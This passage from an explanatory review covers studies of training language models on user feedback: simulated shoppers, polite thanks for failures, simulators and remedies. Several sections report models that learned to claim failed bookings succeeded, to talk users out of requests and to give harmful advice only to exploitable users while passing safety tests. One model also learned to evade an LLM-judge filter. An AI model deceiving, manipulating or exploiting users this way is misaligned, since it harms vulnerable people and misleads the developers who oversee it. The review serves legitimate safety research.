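Real training doesn't copy proportions this neatly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran the loop 127 times, each for up to a simulated year. Most runs used a model with 0.6 billion weights, tiny by current standards, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. Each day the model attempted 30 requests and a simulated shopper reacted. A judge chose which attempts to learn from, and the model trained on them overnight. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 requests kept out of training and scored the results from 0 to 100.

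The study compared five ways of choosing examples. Four of them ran side by side for 14 days, along with a model that never trained:

| Who chose the examples | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own record of whether the purchase was right | 63 |
| The shopper's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the shopper | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

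The models that judged their own work learned quickly and then lost most of what they had gained. Those that didn't hear the shopper averaged 55 on day 7 and half that a week later. Five other runs, in which the model did hear the shopper, lasted a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes ended the year at 61. Kongsilp also tried three designs meant to protect earlier learning, but scores still fell.

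The scores mostly measure whether the model completes a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually browsed until it ran out of steps. Training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the products it bought suited the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had stopped buying. The study shows how a feedback loop can build or destroy a basic habit, but its results may not apply to subtler skills.

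### Polite thanks for a failure

The fifth way of choosing examples used a separate small model, the *reader*, which received the shopper's request and reaction but not what the shopping model had done. The reader was not trained during a run, so the shopping model couldn't change how it was judged.

The first version of the reader worked fairly well with shoppers who said plainly whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp then made the shoppers more lifelike, with vague replies and polite ways of giving up, and built a second version. Three of its five runs scored 3 or less after the first night and never recovered. Each of the three had learned from one to three failures that the reader had misread as successes. In one of these failures, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and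 left.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear judgment of the result, and discarded it if not. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as approval, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This comparison overstates its advantage, because Kongsilp had designed it to avoid that error and its instructions included an example almost identical to one of the shoppers' messages. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

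By day 60 the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their examples were failures. Discarding unclear reactions had left them with about two examples a day, while the runs trained on true outcomes had about 20. The shortage may explain the decline, but some runs with the first reader had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer examples. Kongsilp proposes limiting a run with true outcomes to two examples a day, which would show whether the shortage alone causes the decline.

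Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a higher share of failures among their examples tended to have lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying produces only failures.

The first night is better evidence because all the runs started from about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

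These models had at most six examples on the first night, so a single bad one could dominate the training. Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, so one programmer who reacts politely to a failure could do little harm to its model. But if a large share of users do this, collecting more reactions doesn't remove the error.

### Thanks from customers who can't see the result

Kongsilp's shoppers knew whether they had received the right product. In a second setting, the customer-service test τ²-bench, another language model played customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

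The third reader accepted 444 such conversations as examples over 30 days, and 80% of them were failures. The customers were satisfied, so the reader had interpreted them correctly. Before any training, airline customers clearly approved of 30% of the failures and only 6% of the successes. They may have approved of so few successes because some airline requests break the rules and the right response is to refuse. By the formula above, training on this approval would make failures more common in every round.

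The larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 23% of its test tasks before training and 4% after. When it was trained on true outcomes instead, its score also fell, to 13%, and with only three runs of each kind the difference could be chance. Training can make a model narrower even if every example is right. About three-quarters of the correct examples came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

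### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can also learn to get good ratings by misleading or manipulating users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

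In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as drug use or violent urges. The researchers made some of them *gameable*, so that these users rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It told them apart by descriptions of their character, and could do so even when the descriptions didn't call the gameable users gullible. A developer who read 100 random conversations would find about two with gameable users. The trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

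The researchers instructed the simulator to make the gameable users approve of bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would react this way. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and their 2% result supports this.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of these settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion weights. Half of the users were gameable. Larger models were less likely to single out gameable users for harmful answers in the therapy setting, but more likely to do so in general advice and politics.

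To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy one. In the original version, the model had to infer from a message's writing style that the user wanted approval. One trained model told an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try". Telling the models that they were therapists was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, larger models did less harm. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle cues.

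Safety training protected models in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-weight models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. But a model's answers before the experiment gave little indication of how it would end up, and most standard safety tests didn't predict it either.

Researchers have tested one result of this kind on real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models for a single round on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though it was often rare to begin with. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, for example, while disinformation in its social media posts fell. Real people also preferred that model's new sales pitches, choosing them over the ones it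 wrote before training 56% of the time.

### When praise for a safe answer does harm

In all these experiments, harm came from rewarding bad answers. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that praising good answers can also cause harm, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They used self-distillation, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' follow-up messages. The model, Qwen3-14B, first answered 20 dangerous requests safely, mostly by refusing. A simulated user accepted the refusals with friendly praise.

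After repeated rounds of training, the model complied with up to 55% of the requests in a separate safety test, compared with 31% before. The figure reached as much as 64% when the user's friendly message came with the request instead of after the answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cheerful message slightly changes how likely the model is to begin with words of refusal, and that these small changes add up over the rounds. In tests that used the single word "Excellent" instead of a simulated user, the effect grew with model size across models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights.

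These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers reported results from the stage of training at which the model was most compliant without writing nonsense, and a company would not normally train on 20 dangerous requests repeatedly. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't produce the effect in early trials, though the researchers could find harmless ones that did. The result matters most to developers who apply self-distillation to all messages without sorting them first, since even praise for a refusal may do harm.

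### Comparing the remedies

Checking outcomes is the most direct way to deal with false success, and a company may not have to check everything. In the example with false claims, suppose the company checks a random fifth of the thanked attempts and discards any failures it finds. False claims then become training examples 80% of the time and successes 90% of the time, so training favors successes. After 12 rounds, the model would succeed at 86% of its tasks instead of 30%.

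This works only if the check can detect every kind of failure. Williams and colleagues used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filtering could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. In the formula's terms, the check lowered the share of one kind of failure that got through, but another kind replaced it.

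Where a company can't check the outcome, it can sometimes show people a likely one before asking for their opinion. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on simulated judgements. For one version, the simulated customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the customer first learned whether the product met their requirements. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots to choose products whose features they couldn't see:

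| | Judged immediately | Judged after seeing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

In an A/B test that asked people to rate the chat right after it ended, the two chatbots would have scored equally well. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation of the outcome helps, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by persuasion, as it can a customer's rating. But it is much easier to simulate whether a television has the right resolution than whether someone will regret leaving their job.

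Discarding unclear reactions removes many mistakes caused by politeness, but it leaves fewer examples and doesn't help when a customer is sincerely wrong. Kongsilp recommends trusting a reaction only if the user could check the result. Someone who has run the program a coding assistant wrote would qualify, but someone who has just been told that their flight is cancelled would not.

When Kongsilp's models judged themselves, they may have lowered the standard as they got worse. A fixed judge prevents this, but it repeats the same mistakes every night, and the model can learn to exploit them, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. A company could retrain the judge on checked cases from time to time, as long as the model being judged has no part in it.

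The last remedy is to mix user reactions with other rewards or examples. Kongsilp suggests adding verified outcomes where they exist, but did not test this. Williams and colleagues mixed in general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. A mix probably helps only if the added material covers the situations in which users reward the wrong thing. For example, a few bookings with verified outcomes should do more to prevent lies about bookings than thousands of examples of refusing to explain how to build a weapon.

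### Simulated users and small models

Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could make the results of these experiments too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found, for example, that 49.0% of the messages from users played by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of those from people, so real customers might thank an agent less often when it fails than Kongsilp's simulated shoppers did. Kongsilp also chose how often the shoppers gave up politely, so the number of runs that collapsed depends partly on that choice.

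Simulated users may also be better than real users at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had agreed or disagreed with something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users objected more often when the chatbot disagreed with them (20.5%) than when it agreed (8.2%). The main simulator objected 27.1% of the time in both cases and reacted mostly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot wrongly agreed with the user, this simulator objected in 58% of its replies, compared with 12% for real users. A model trained on feedback from such a simulator would therefore get more warnings about this kind of mistake than one trained on feedback from real users. Some of the other simulators Huang tested reacted to disagreement more like real users.

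Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that affect how a feedback loop develops over time. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in real conversations, sycophancy by the user and by the model reinforced each other, whereas a model talking to a simulated user became less sycophantic when the user became more so. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that when a particular customer loses interest in reality, the simulated version of that customer does not. Some dissatisfied users of a real product leave and stop complaining, while simulated users stay and keep complaining. Researchers can't correct for all these differences with a single adjustment, because the errors vary in direction. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

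The models were also small. The largest in any of these training experiments had 32 billion weights, and Kongsilp's had at most 1.7 billion. A more capable model may judge its own work better and need fewer examples, but it may also be better at working out what each user wants to hear. Eshuijs and colleagues found that size helped in one setting and hurt in two others, so we can't predict from these results whether the leading models would be safer or more dangerous in the same loop.
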